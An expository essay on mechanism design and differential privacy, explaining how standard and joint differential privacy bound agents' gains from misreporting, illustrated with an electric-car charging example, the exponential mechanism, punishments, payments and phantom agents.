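# Joint and standard differential privacy as ways to make truthful reporting worthwhile

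## Background: private reports and the temptation to misreport

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies rules for making joint decisions from information people hold privately. An auctioneer does not know what the bidders would pay, and a navigation service does not know where the drivers are going. Both have to ask, and the people they ask may do better by lying. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how far one person's data can shift the results of a computation, was first used to protect people whose records are in databases. In *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, McSherry and Talwar showed that it can also discourage lying, because someone with little effect on the outcome has little incentive to lie. Standard differential privacy applies this limit to the whole result, while joint differential privacy leaves out the part that goes to the person reporting.

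The vocabulary comes from game theory. An *agent* is a participant who holds private data and acts in its own interest. Its *type* is that data, including what it values. Its *report* is what it says about its type, whether true or false. A *mechanism* is a rule, possibly random, that turns all the reports into one output for each agent. A *payoff* is a number that measures how well an agent does, averaged over the coin flips if the mechanism is random. A *best response* is the action that gives an agent the highest payoff, given what the others do. Nisan's *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* uses what economists call private values, meaning that an agent's payoff depends on its own type and on everybody's actions, so other agents' types affect it only through what those agents do.

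Classical models end when the mechanism announces its outcome. *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz, 2010) adds a stage in which each agent acts on that outcome. For example, parents pick one of the schools the city has built, and customers decide whether to buy at the posted price. This choice need not match what the agent reported earlier, and much of the problem with misreporting comes from that mismatch.

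### A thousand car owners

Suppose that 1,000 owners of electric cars share a charging network, and each asks the operator for an evening slot or a night slot. An evening slot is worth 0.9 to an "evening" owner and 0.1 to a "night" owner. A night slot is free and worth 0 to everyone. The operator counts the requests and sets a surcharge on evening charging of 0.6 if more than 500 owners ask for evening, and 0.2 otherwise. Only owners who charge in the evening pay the surcharge, and an owner can ask for one slot and use the other.

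Once owners know the surcharge, their best response at either price is to charge at the time that fits their type. An evening owner gets 0.3 or 0.7 from charging in the evening, depending on the surcharge, and 0 from charging at night. A night owner would lose 0.5 or 0.1 by charging in the evening.

The request is a different matter. Take exactly 501 evening owners, and let everyone but one of them ask honestly. The remaining evening owner faces these payoffs:

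| Request | Evening requests in total | Surcharge | Payoff if she charges in the evening | Payoff if she charges at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evening (true) | 501 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Night (false) | 500 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 |

By asking for night and charging in the evening anyway, she pays 0.2 instead of 0.6 and gains 0.4. The other 500 evening owners also save 0.4 each. The same 501 cars still charge in the evening, but the operator's takings fall from 300.6 to 100.2.

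Her lie helps her only if exactly 500 other owners ask for evening, because her request decides the surcharge only in that case. An evening owner who knows nothing about the others can therefore reason that asking for night never hurts her and might help. If all 501 evening owners reason this way, the operator receives 1,000 requests for night and sets the low surcharge, even though the evening will be crowded.

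### Truthful, nearly truthful, truthful among the truthful

A mechanism is *dominant-strategy truthful* if reporting one's true type is a best response whatever the others report. The textbook example is William Vickrey's second-price auction. Nisan first considers an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays her own bid. A bidder who values the item at 8 then gains nothing by bidding 8, even if she wins. If she knew that the highest rival bid was below 8, she would bid just above it instead. In Vickrey's auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid. If the best rival bid is 5, every bid above 5 wins at a price of 5, so she does as well by bidding 8 as by bidding anything else. If the best rival bid is 10, she can win only by paying 10 for something worth 8 to her, so she can't do better than bidding 8 and losing.

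Nisan also proves more generally that, in a truthful mechanism, the price an agent pays for a given outcome depends only on the others' reports, so the agent's own report can affect the payment only by changing the outcome. The charging surcharge breaks this condition because the same outcome for the owner, a car that charges in the evening, costs her 0.6 after one request and 0.2 after the other.

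Exact truthfulness is often too much to hope for. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Nisan derives, concerns rules that pick one of three or more alternatives from people's rankings, without payments. If every alternative can win and nobody can ever gain by misreporting, the rule is a dictatorship: one voter's favourite always wins. One way out is to tolerate small gains. Write $u_i(r_i, r_{-i})$ for the payoff that agent $i$ gets when it reports $r_i$, the others report $r_{-i}$, and it then makes the best of the outcome. A mechanism is *approximately truthful*, or η-truthful, if for every agent $i$ with true type $t_i$, every false report $r_i'$ and all reports of the others,

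$$u_i(t_i, r_{-i}) \ge u_i(r_i', r_{-i}) - \eta.$$

No agent can gain more than η by misreporting. Whether η is small depends on the scale of the payoffs, which Roth (2014), in *Intro to Differential Privacy for Game Theorists, and Digital Goods Auctions*, fixes between 0 and 1. Roth is most interested in the case where η tends to zero as the number of agents grows, and calls this asymptotic truthfulness. The charging scheme falls short of this. Its η is 0.4, more than half of the most that any owner can get, and would still be 0.4 in a network of a million owners with the cut-off at 500,000.

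*Ex-post Nash equilibrium* is a somewhat weaker requirement than dominance. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent gains by deviating alone. Truth-telling is an ex-post Nash equilibrium if this holds for every possible combination of types, so that truth is best for each agent whatever the others' types are, provided that the others are truthful. Kalai explains in *Ex-Post Stability in Large Games* that an agent who learned everyone else's type and action afterwards would still not want to change its own action. In the approximate version, such an agent could have gained at most η by changing it.

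Nisan shows that dominant-strategy and ex-post Nash equilibria differ only because of actions that nobody takes in equilibrium. Without those actions in the game, an ex-post Nash equilibrium becomes an equilibrium in dominant strategies. For the car owners, these actions are asking for one slot and using the other. If the chargers slowed down when too many cars plugged in, dominance would require honesty to be best even against hundreds of owners who ask for night and turn up in the evening, while an ex-post equilibrium would require it to be best only against owners who charge when they said they would.

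Neither requirement involves probabilities, and the surcharge looks much less bad when they are included. If each of the other 999 owners is an evening type with probability one half, independently of the rest, exactly 500 of them ask for evening about 2.5% of the time. The lie then gains about 0.01 on average, and less as the network grows. Azevedo and Budish (2019), in *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, defend a criterion of this kind, which considers an agent who takes prices as independent of her own report and requires truth-telling to be approximately optimal once the market is large enough. The surcharge would probably pass. But the criterion assumes that types come from a probability distribution, and Cummings, Kearns and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy and Truthful Equilibrium Selection for Aggregative Games*, point out that they do not need this assumption. It is also fragile here,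 because an owner who has learned that last night's count was 501 does not face a 2.5% chance of being decisive. The worst-case η of 0.4 describes that owner.

### Large games

Intuitively, lying should matter less in a crowd. The usual way to make "crowd" precise is to limit how much agents affect each other. *Robust Mediators in Large Games* (Kearns, Pai and colleagues, 2015) calls a game *λ-large* if one agent's change of action, with all other actions held fixed, changes any *other* agent's payoff by at most λ. The agent's own payoff may change by any amount. *Privacy and Mechanism Design* (Pai and Roth, 2013) gives the example of a commuter who switches roads, which may make her own trip much longer while barely affecting anyone else's.

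The interesting range is λ of about 1/n, where n is the number of agents. Cummings and colleagues point out that if λ shrinks much faster than 1/n, even the combined actions of all the other agents hardly matter to any one agent, so little strategic interaction remains.

The *sensitivity* of a quantity is the largest change that one agent's report or action can make to it. For traffic, Kearns and colleagues start from the sensitivity of a single road, which is the most delay that one extra car can add there. If this is σ and there are m roads, the game is λ-large with λ = mσ, because a driver who changes route can affect another driver on at most m roads.

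*Large Games* (Gradwohl and Kalai, 2021) reviews results showing that equilibria become much more robust as the number of players grows. But the car owners show that a large game does not by itself remove the temptation to lie. Once the operator has set the surcharge, the time at which one owner charges does not affect anyone else's payoff, so λ is 0 and the charging stage is as large as a game can be by this measure. The number of evening requests has a sensitivity of only 1 in 1,000, but a single request can still move everyone's surcharge by 0.4, because the operator's cut-off falls between the 500th and the 501st request. Kalai's result that equilibria with many players are approximately ex-post Nash depends on a continuity condition, and conditions of this kind rule out such jumps.

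Kearns, Pai and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanism Design in Large Games*, observe that an agent with only a small effect on the others' payoffs can still substantially affect what a mechanism computes from the reports, such as which of several equilibria it selects. Nissim and colleagues require that one report change the score of each possible decision by at most a constant divided by n, but they note that the best-scoring decision can still flip, with a large effect on the agent whose report flipped it. So the mechanism's output must itself have low sensitivity, and low sensitivity in the payoffs or in the raw counts that go into the output is not enough.

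A simple fix for the car owners is to make the surcharge rise linearly, from 0.2 when nobody asks for evening to 0.6 when all 1,000 do. One request then changes the surcharge by 0.0004, and η falls from 0.4 to 0.0004.

### What a lie gains, and what the truth gains

Under the straight-line surcharge, an evening owner always saves 0.0004 by asking for night and charging in the evening, whatever the others do. The usual argument for accepting a small η is that nobody will bother to work out a lie for so little, which assumes that people tell the truth unless they have a reason not to. But an owner may find it easier to tick "night", or may prefer that the operator not know her habits, and she loses nothing by doing so.

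Two quantities are in play, and it is easy to run them together:

- *How much can a lie gain?* This is the largest possible value of the payoff from lying minus the payoff from the truth. A guarantee takes the form of an upper bound, η, and a small η is good.
- *How much does the truth gain over a lie?* This is the smallest possible value of the payoff from the truth minus the payoff from lying. A useful guarantee here is a lower bound above zero.

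A small η does not determine how much owners gain by reporting truthfully. If an operator ignored all the requests and charged 0.4 every evening, η would be exactly 0, but owners would gain nothing by telling the truth.

If the straight-line surcharge stays but the chargers are locked, each car can charge only in the slot its owner asked for. An evening owner who asks for night gets 0 instead of at least 0.3. A night owner who asks for evening pays at least 0.2 for something worth 0.1. Every owner now does better by at least 0.1 by telling the truth. The lock changes only how much an owner's request matters to that owner. Each request still has the same slight effect on the price, and the other 999 owners would not notice the difference.

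Nissim and colleagues include this second quantity in their model as the *gap*. For each possible lie, they find the decision under which acting on the lie would hurt the liar most, and measure the loss. The gap is the smallest of these losses over all agents, types and lies. When it is above zero, a mechanism that sometimes makes agents act on their reports can make honesty strictly better than any lie.

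## Standard differential privacy: why lies gain little and truth gains little

The straight-line surcharge limits the gain from a lie to 0.0004 only if owners care about nothing except their charging. Suppose one of the 501 evening owners has bet her neighbour that the surcharge will be no higher than 0.4, and winning is worth 1 to her. If everyone asks honestly, the surcharge is 0.4004 and she loses, but she can lower it to exactly 0.4 and win by asking for night. The operator cannot foresee every such stake, but differential privacy covers them all because it limits how far one report can shift the probability of any outcome, whatever that outcome is worth to the person reporting.

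### The definition

Write $M(r)$ for the whole result when the agents report $r = (r_1, \dots, r_n)$. It is a list with one output for each agent. The mechanism $M$ satisfies *standard differential privacy* with parameters ε and δ if

$$\Pr[M(r_i, r_{-i}) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(r_i', r_{-i}) \in S] + \delta$$

for every agent $i$, every pair of reports $r_i$ and $r_i'$, all reports $r_{-i}$ of the others and every event $S$. An event is any set of possible results, such as all those in which the surcharge is above 0.4. It can also be all those in which owner 17 gets an evening slot. The inequality therefore limits how much owner 17's request can affect her own slot, as well as how much it can affect other people's.

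The smaller ε is, the less influence one report can have. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 1.105, so an event that has a 20% chance after one report has a chance between 18.1% and 22.1% after any other. If ε is also 0, the reports have no effect. The parameter δ lets the probabilities differ by a small additional amount. It has to be far below 1/n, because a mechanism that publishes the full report of one randomly chosen agent satisfies the inequality with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n. McSherry and Talwar use δ = 0.

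With δ = 0, a mechanism whose result depends on the reports must be random to meet this standard. Without randomness, changing a report that affects the result takes the probability of the old result from 1 to 0, which no finite factor allows. The straight-line surcharge fails for this reason, even though one request changes it by only 0.0004.

### Noise, post-processing and composition

The usual remedy is to add random noise to the true answer, as *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2016) describes. For a count, the operator can draw the noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε, whose density at $x$ is $\frac{\varepsilon}{2}e^{-\varepsilon|x|}$. The density of the noisy count at a number $z$ is then proportional to $e^{-\varepsilon|z-501|}$ if the true count is 501, and to $e^{-\varepsilon|z-500|}$ if it is 500. The distances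 from $z$ to 500 and to 501 differ by at most 1, so the densities differ by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. For a quantity with sensitivity Δ, noise of scale Δ/ε has the same effect.

At ε = 0.1 the noise has scale 10, and it throws the count off by more than 30 requests about 5% of the time. An error of 30 requests changes the straight-line surcharge by 0.012. In a network of a million owners, the noise would be no larger, and an error of 30 would hardly matter.

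*Post-processing* is any use of a private result that doesn't go back to the reports, and it cannot weaken the guarantee. If the operator works out the surcharge from the noisy count alone, the surcharge is as private as the count. Under repeated use, the values of ε add up, which is called *composition*. Thirty evenings at ε = 0.1 come to ε = 3 for the month, and $e^3$ is about 20, so an owner's requests over a month can have far more influence than one evening's request. Similarly, if $k$ agents change their reports together, the factor rises from $e^{\varepsilon}$ to $e^{k\varepsilon}$.

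### From probabilities to payoffs

McSherry and Talwar observed in 2007 that this limit on probabilities is also a limit on what a lie can gain. Take an agent with a fixed true type, and hold the others' reports fixed as well. Let $u(o)$ be the payoff the agent gets from the result $o$ once it has made the best of it, and suppose that this payoff always lies between 0 and 1. The agent's type stays the same when its report changes, so $u$ is the same function whether the agent lies or not. Only the probabilities differ. Write $P(o)$ for the probability of $o$ after the truth and $Q(o)$ for its probability after a lie. Then

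$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{lie}}[u] = \sum_o Q(o)\,u(o) \le \sum_o e^{\varepsilon} P(o)\,u(o) = e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{truth}}[u].$$

The inequality applies the definition to each result separately, and it needs $u$ to be non-negative. Subtracting the payoff from the truth on both sides gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{lie}}[u] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{truth}}[u] \le (e^{\varepsilon}-1)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{truth}}[u] \le e^{\varepsilon}-1,$$

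which is about ε when ε is small. So the mechanism is η-truthful with η = $e^{\varepsilon}-1$. Roth starts from the other end, with $\mathbb{E}_{\text{truth}}[u] \ge e^{-\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{lie}}[u]$, and gets η = ε.

If payoffs can be negative, the multiplicative step fails, because an expected payoff of 0 can change to another value, and multiplying 0 by any factor still gives 0. In *Mechanism Design and Differential Privacy*, Nissim and Xiao handle payoffs between −1 and 1 by splitting them into positive and negative parts, which limits the change in expected payoff to $2(e^{\varepsilon}-1)$. In general, the limit is about ε times the payoff range, the difference between the best and worst payoffs, so it can be large even when ε is small if the range is very large.

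If the operator applies the straight-line formula to the noisy count, with ε = 0.1, the owner with the bet wins when that count is 500 or less. This happens 45.2% of the time if she asks for evening and 50% of the time if she asks for night, so her lie gains about 0.048, compared with 1 without noise. Noise also reduces η under the original cut-off surcharge, from 0.4 to 0.019, if the operator charges 0.6 whenever the noisy count is above 500.

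The operator did not need to know about the bet, because the privacy bound holds for any payoff function with a limited range. Vickrey's auction, by contrast, is truthful because its payment rule fits what bidders want. Roth also shows the converse, that a mechanism is differentially private if the payoff inequality holds for every non-negative function. If a payoff function is 1 when some event happens and 0 otherwise, its expected value is the probability of that event, so the payoff inequality bounds that probability as differential privacy requires. When δ = 0, the definition is therefore equivalent to the payoff inequality, which is a statement about incentives.

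McSherry and Talwar add that the guarantee extends to coalitions and to repeated use. The payoff function can be the sum of a coalition's payoffs, so the guarantee holds even if members pay one another. But the protection weakens quickly as the coalition grows. For ten owners acting together at ε = 0.1, the factor is $e^1$, or about 2.7.

### Choosing a price at random

McSherry and Talwar's main application is selling something that costs nothing to copy, such as a music file. The seller collects bids and wants to set the single price that brings in the most revenue. Adding noise to that price would be a mistake because even a small increase can eliminate the revenue. If 100 buyers each value the file at 0.50, a price of 0.50 earns 50 and a price of 0.51 earns nothing.

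Their solution, the *exponential mechanism*, gives each possible price a score and then draws a price at random, with much better odds for higher scores. The score $q(r, p)$ is the revenue that the price $p$ would earn if the bids $r$ were true. If Δ is the sensitivity of the score, the probability of choosing $p$ is

$$\Pr[p] = \frac{e^{\varepsilon q(r,p)/2\Delta}}{\sum_{p'} e^{\varepsilon q(r,p')/2\Delta}}.$$

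Changing one bid changes each score by at most Δ. The numerator and denominator therefore each change by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon/2}$, so their ratio changes by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. In the auction, no bidder spends more than 1, so Δ is at most 1.

With the 100 buyers above, ε = 0.1 and possible prices of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, the scores are 25, 50 and 0. The mechanism picks the best price 73% of the time, the low price 21% and the high price 6%. With 1,000 such buyers, the scores are ten times as large, and the chance of missing the best price drops to about four in a million.

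In practice, a seller would consider more than three prices. Roth lets the seller choose among $n$ evenly spaced prices and shows that, with probability 99%, revenue falls short of the best single price by an amount of order $(\log n)/\varepsilon$. At ε = 0.1, Roth's bounds allow a shortfall of about 231 with 1,000 bidders, which could be a large part of the revenue, and about 369 with a million bidders, which is probably negligible. The best exactly truthful auction that Roth knew of loses an amount of order $\sqrt{n}$, so for a fixed ε, the approximately truthful auction loses less in large markets. But if the seller also wants η to vanish as the market grows and sets ε = $1/\sqrt{n}$, as Roth suggests, the loss is of order $\sqrt{n}\log n$, slightly worse than the exactly truthful auction. Nissim and colleagues criticize McSherry and Talwar's framework for leaving the choice of ε open.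 A lower ε improves incentives but worsens the result, and the framework provides no way to weigh the two.

### The same inequality, run backwards

The derivation doesn't depend on which report is true, so the truth can also gain at most $e^{\varepsilon}-1$ over a lie. Nissim and colleagues state the symmetric result that, for payoffs between 0 and 1 and ε below 1, an agent's expected payoffs from any two strategies differ by less than 2ε. They describe the agents as nearly indifferent among all strategies. Roth likewise objects that every report becomes approximately dominant, and asks why people should then tell the truth.

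A more careful argument gives the exact limit. Let $R$ be the payoff range, with payoffs shifted to run from 0 to $R$. Let $S$ be the set of results that are more likely after the truth than after the lie, and let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities of $S$ after the truth and the lie, respectively. Only results in $S$ can add to the truth's advantage, and they add at most $R$ times their extra probability, so the advantage is at most $R(p-q)$.

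Now apply the definition with δ = 0, once to $S$ and once to its complement:

$$p \le e^{\varepsilon} q, \qquad 1-q \le e^{\varepsilon}(1-p).$$

Adding these gives $1+(p-q) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,(1-(p-q))$, and therefore

$$p-q \le \frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1} = \tanh(\varepsilon/2).$$

Lying instead of telling the truth can raise or lower a person's expected payoff by at most $R\tanh(\varepsilon/2)$. For small ε this is about $R\varepsilon/2$, half the earlier estimate.

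Suppose the car owners' chargers are again locked, now to the slot that the operator allots, and the surcharge stays at 0.4 whatever people ask for. To an evening owner, an evening slot is worth 0.5 and a night slot is worth 0. If the operator honours every request, an evening owner gains 0.5 more by asking truthfully than by lying.

Under standard differential privacy the operator cannot do that, because the owner's slot is part of the result. Suppose the operator uses a symmetric rule, which gives each owner the slot she asks for with probability $p$, whether that is evening or night. An owner who asks for evening gets evening with probability $p$, and one who asks for night gets evening with probability $1-p$. The definition requires $p \le e^{\varepsilon}(1-p)$, so $p is at most 52.5% when ε = 0.1. At that maximum, the truth is worth 0.2625 and the lie 0.2375, a difference of 0.025. An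 asymmetric rule cannot increase the difference, since the limit of $0.5\tanh(\varepsilon/2)$ applies to every rule.

| ε | Chance of getting the requested slot, at most | Truth beats the lie by at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.025 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.231 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.453 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.493 |
| Requests honoured | 100% | 0.5 |

At ε = 0.1 the operator assigns slots almost at random, and about 475 of the 1,000 owners get a slot they did not ask for. The privacy doesn't prevent any lies either, because with a fixed surcharge and every request honoured, no owner could gain by misreporting anyway. Raising ε restores the reward for honesty but also raises the general limit on what a lie can gain. At ε = 3 that limit is 91% of the payoff range.

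### A mechanism in which everyone should lie

Near indifference is a problem because the small incentive that remains can favour lying, as it does in an example from Nissim and colleagues. A seller of a digital good faces buyers who value it at either 0.5 + μ or 1 + μ, where μ is between 0 and 0.5. The price can be 0.5 or 1. The seller asks the buyers for their values, picks a price with the exponential mechanism and posts it. Each buyer then decides whether to buy, regardless of the value she reported.

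Every buyer prefers the lower price. A high-value buyer gains 0.5 + μ when the price is 0.5 and μ when it is 1. A low-value buyer gains μ at the lower price and doesn't buy at the higher one. Announcing the low value always makes the lower price more likely, so it is a dominant strategy for both types.

Let there be 1,000 buyers, all with the high value, and let ε = 0.1. If $h$ of them announce the high value, the score is 500 for the low price and $h$ for the high price, so the mechanism chooses the high price with probability

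$$\frac{1}{1+e^{0.05(500-h)}}.$$

When everyone is honest, the high price is practically certain, the seller earns 1,000, and a single liar gains less than a trillionth. Even when the announcements are evenly split, which is when one report matters most, a lie gains only about 0.006. The mechanism therefore meets the definition of approximate truthfulness very well. But if all 1,000 buyers play their dominant strategy, $h$ is 0, the low price is practically certain, and the seller earns 500.

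The privacy guarantee does not rule this out, because it limits only the effect of a single changed report. For 1,000 changed reports at ε = 0.1, the bound is a factor of $e^{100}$, which is too large to be useful. The seller is therefore relying on buyers not to bother lying for so little gain.

### Can standard privacy ensure truthfulness?

McSherry and Talwar see the limited incentive to lie as an advantage of differential privacy. Chen, Egerstedt and Wang (2025), in *Ensuring Truthfulness in Distributed Aggregative Optimization*, write that conventional differential privacy cannot ensure truthfulness, because it makes all inputs indistinguishable and so removes the incentive to be truthful. They base their own algorithm on joint differential privacy instead. The two positions are compatible, because the inequality above limits both how much a lie can gain, which is McSherry and Talwar's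 concern, and how much the truth can gain, which is Chen, Egerstedt and Wang's.

Taken literally, the 2025 statement is too strong. Chen, Egerstedt and Wang prove that their own algorithm is η-truthful, but standard differential privacy also guarantees η-truthfulness, with η = $R\tanh(\varepsilon/2)$, whenever payoffs have a bounded range. Their objection holds if "ensuring truthfulness" means giving agents a substantial reason to be honest. "Indistinguishable" is also a matter of degree, since at ε = 5 the car owners keep nearly all of their reward for honesty.

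Under standard differential privacy, the incentive can also favour the truth. In *Truthful Mechanisms for Agents that Value Privacy*, Chen, Chong and colleagues describe a differentially private election between two candidates, in which the winner is whoever has the majority after noise is added. Voting for one's favourite can only raise that candidate's chance of winning, so honesty is exactly dominant. The privacy inequality limits the size of the incentive but not its direction, which favours the truth in this election and a lie in the pricing example.

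Chen, Chong and colleagues point out that when the truth gains people so little, they may lie to protect their privacy. Nissim and Xiao note that this can happen even in a second-price auction, where the published price reveals the second-highest bid and a bidder may lower her bid to keep it secret. In the noisy election, however, the loss of privacy shrinks along with the incentive to be honest. For most values of the noise, one vote doesn't change the winner, so the result reveals nothing about that vote. When the vote does decide the winner, an honest voter gets the candidate she wants, and a smaller ε can make the harm to her privacy as small as necessary. Chen, Chong and colleagues conclude that voters do best to be honest once ε is small enough for how much they care about privacy.

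That argument covers only harm from what the result reveals. If a car owner dislikes the operator itself knowing her habits, reporting them truthfully harms her whatever ε is. If that harm is 0.03, she will ask for the wrong slot at ε = 0.1, because the truth is otherwise worth only 0.025 more to her than the lie.

Roth replies to the objection about indifference by arguing that typical applications don't make the whole result private. In Roth's version of the digital auction, the seller draws the price with the exponential mechanism and then sells only to bidders who bid at least that price. Someone who values the good at 0.8 and bids 0.1 hardly affects the price, but if the price is 0.5, she doesn't get the good and misses a gain of 0.3. The price satisfies standard differential privacy, but the list of who gets a copy doesn't, because at a price of 0.5 her own bid decides whether she is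 on it.

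## Adding punishments or payments to standard differential privacy

Roth's auction gives buyers a reason to be honest by holding them to their bids. Pai and Roth's general condition for this to work is that an agent's payoff must depend on its report as well as on the outcome, and that under every outcome the true report must serve the agent at least as well as a false one. Big lies then lower the agent's payoff, but small ones can still raise it. Suppose a buyer values the file at 0.80, which is one of the possible prices. If she bids 0.79, a price of 0.80 becomes slightly less likely and all the others slightly more likely. She loses nothing by missing a sale at 0.80, because she would have paid exactly what the file is worth to her, and she gains from the better odds of a lower price.

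### A rare punishment

Nissim and colleagues get exact truthfulness by choosing randomly between two mechanisms. With probability $1-q$, they run the exponential mechanism and let agents respond to its decision as they like. With probability $q$, they ignore the reports, pick a decision at random, and restrict each agent to the response that would be best for the type it reported. This restriction doesn't hurt an honest agent, which would have chosen that response anyway, but an agent that lied may be forced into a response that is worse for its true type.

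Let γ be the gap, the least that any lie loses under the decision that punishes it most. Let $\tilde p$ be a lower bound on the chance that the random draw picks that decision. A lie then costs at least $q\tilde p\gamma$ on average through the punishing branch. With payoffs between 0 and 1 and ε below 1, it gains less than 2ε through the private branch. Honesty is therefore strictly better than any lie if

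$$q\,\tilde p\,\gamma \ge 2\varepsilon.$$

If μ = 0.25 in the example with 1,000 high-value buyers for whom lying was a dominant strategy, the good is worth 1.25 to each of them and would be worth 0.75 to a low-value buyer. The two types act differently only at a price of 1, so the punishing branch should always post that price. A high-value buyer who announced the low value is then not allowed to buy and misses a gain of 0.25, while a low-value buyer who announced the high value must buy at a loss of 0.25.

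At ε = 0.1, the general condition requires $q$ to be at least 0.8, so the original mechanism would run at most a fifth of the time. But that condition assumes a lie could gain as much as 2ε. In this market a lie gains at most 0.00625, so punishing in one sale out of 40 is enough to make honesty the dominant strategy, and the seller earns almost 1,000 instead of 500. If all the buyers had the low value, the seller would sell nothing in the punishing branch, which would cost 12.5 out of 500 on average.

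A larger ε gives better decisions in the lottery's private branch but requires more frequent punishment. Nissim and colleagues choose ε to balance the two losses, which keeps the total loss to order $\sqrt{\ln n/n}$, on a scale where the best possible result is at most 1. But the constants matter. For this market, their formula allows a loss of 0.89 per buyer with 1,000 buyers, which guarantees almost nothing, and 0.042 with a million. In the larger market, ε is about 0.0018 and the seller punishes 1.4% of the time.

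Punishment without privacy is not enough to make buyers report truthfully. In another example from the same paper, $n$ buyers value a good at either 1/n or 1 + μ. The seller usually posts whichever of the prices 1/n and 1 would earn more if the announcements were true, but occasionally uses a mechanism that punishes lying. If everybody announces 1/n, the price is 1/n. A single high-value buyer who told the truth would raise the price she pays to 1, and the rare punishment for lying is too weak to outweigh that loss. Universal lying is therefore an equilibrium, and the seller earns 1/n per buyer. This equilibrium survives even if the seller always holds buyers to their announcements, because someone who announced 1/n may still buy at 1/n.

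The choice of punishment also affects how large ε can be. Suppose a city is placing three schools on a road with eleven evenly spaced sites, and families may lie about where they live. If the punishing branch draws from all 1,331 placements, $\tilde p$ is 1/1,331, and ε can be at most 0.00004 even if the city punishes every time. Nissim and colleagues instead put one school at a random site and the other two together at the next site along. For any false address, at least one of these ten placements sends the family to the wrong one of the two neighbouring sites. This raises $\tilde p$ to 1/10 and the limit on ε to 0.005.

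The construction weakens privacy because the restrictions reveal the agents' types, as *Is Privacy Compatible with Truthfulness?* (Xiao, 2012) points out. In the pricing example, the seller bars a buyer from buying with probability 2.5% if she announces the low value and never if she announces the high one. Differential privacy requires these two probabilities to be within a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$ of each other, which is impossible for any finite $\varepsilon$ when one of them is 0. The designer must also be able to enforce the restrictions. A city that assigns pupils to schools can do this, but a shop can hardly make a customer pay 1 for something worth 0.75 to her.

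### Payments for a shared decision

Huang and Kannan, in *The Exponential Mechanism for Social Welfare*, keep the decision differentially private and use payments instead of restrictions. They start from the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, a generalisation of Vickrey's auction. It picks the outcome with the highest total reported value and charges each agent the loss its report causes the others. Each agent then does best when the total value is highest, so it has reason to report its values truthfully.

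The exponential mechanism doesn't maximise total value, because it picks worse outcomes some of the time. Huang and Kannan found that it does maximise something close to it. Let $v_i(o)$, between 0 and 1, be agent $i$'s reported value for outcome $o$, and use the total value as the score. Among all probability distributions over outcomes, the one that the exponential mechanism uses gives the highest possible value of

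$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i v_i(o)\Big] + \frac{2}{\varepsilon}H,$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the distribution, a measure of how spread out it is. The same fact is well known in physics, where a gas at a fixed temperature settles into the distribution that minimises its free energy.

The VCG recipe then carries over. Agent $i$ pays

$$p_i = \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\ln\sum_o e^{\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\sum_{k\neq i}v_k(o)} \;-\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\neq i}v_k(o)\Big] \;-\; \frac{2}{\varepsilon}H.$$

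The first term is the highest that the sum of value and entropy could be without agent $i$, and the other two are the other agents' expected value and the entropy term once $i$ takes part. Agent $i$'s payoff, its own expected value minus this payment, therefore equals the whole quantity that the mechanism maximises, minus a term that its report cannot affect. The mechanism maximises the right quantity only if the agent reports its true values, so truthful reporting is a dominant strategy. As ε grows, the entropy term shrinks and the rule approaches VCG.

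Suppose the car owners are choosing between a northern and a southern site for a new charger. One owner values the northern site at 0.5 and the southern one at 0, while the other 999 value the two sites equally in total. At ε = 0.1, the northern site has a 50.6% chance of being chosen if she is honest and a 51.2% chance if she claims to value it at 1. Without payments, exaggerating would gain her 0.0031. With payments, exaggerating would also raise what she pays from 0.0016 to 0.0062, leaving her 0.0016 worse off overall. She therefore has an incentive to be honest, though it is still tiny.

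The loss in total value is moderate when there are few outcomes. Placing three hospitals on 20 possible sites gives 1,140 outcomes, and at ε = 0.1 the standard accuracy bound for the exponential mechanism limits the loss to about 200 with 95% probability. A loss of that size is large for 1,000 residents, whose total value is at most 1,000, but negligible for a million residents.

Payments depend on the reports, so they need protection too. Huang and Kannan add Laplace noise to each bill, with scale $1/\varepsilon$ if each agent sees only its own bill and $n/\varepsilon$ if all bills are public. The owner who owes 0.0016 would receive a bill with noise of scale 10 in the private case and 10,000 in the public one. The noise averages zero, so it does not affect the incentives of someone who cares only about expected payoffs, but few people seem likely to accept such a bill. Huang and Kannan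 note that noise designed for a particular problem might be smaller.

### Phantom agents

Xiao starts with a mechanism that is already truthful and makes it private. The method suits problems with few possible types, where only the number of agents of each type matters. Xiao adds random noise to each count and runs the original mechanism on the noisy counts. For any fixed draw of the noise, an agent faces the original mechanism with some fictional agents added. The original mechanism is truthful whatever the other agents report, so it remains truthful when fictional agents are added.

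This argument fails if noise can push a count below zero, and rounding negative counts up to zero does not clearly fix it. Xiao therefore limits the noise to between −τ and τ and adds τ to every count, so the number of fictional agents is never negative. With ten types, a privacy parameter of 0.2 and δ equal to one in a million, τ is about 162. This adds about 1,620 fictional agents on average, which is more than the 1,000 real car owners but would have little effect in a network of a million.

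The method needs no money if the original mechanism needs none. An example is choosing a site on a line for people who each want it close to home. Choosing the median of the reported addresses is truthful, because a lie that moves the median can only move it further from the liar. Xiao shows that the exponential mechanism is not truthful here. Suppose one person lives at 0 and another at 2/3, on a line from 0 to 1. If the second person claims to live at 1, every site has the same total distance, so the mechanism draws uniformly. If she is honest, sites beyond 2/3 have a larger total distance and become less likely. Those sites are closer to her on average than the sites between 0 and 2/3, so honesty leaves her worse off.

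### When disclosure itself hurts

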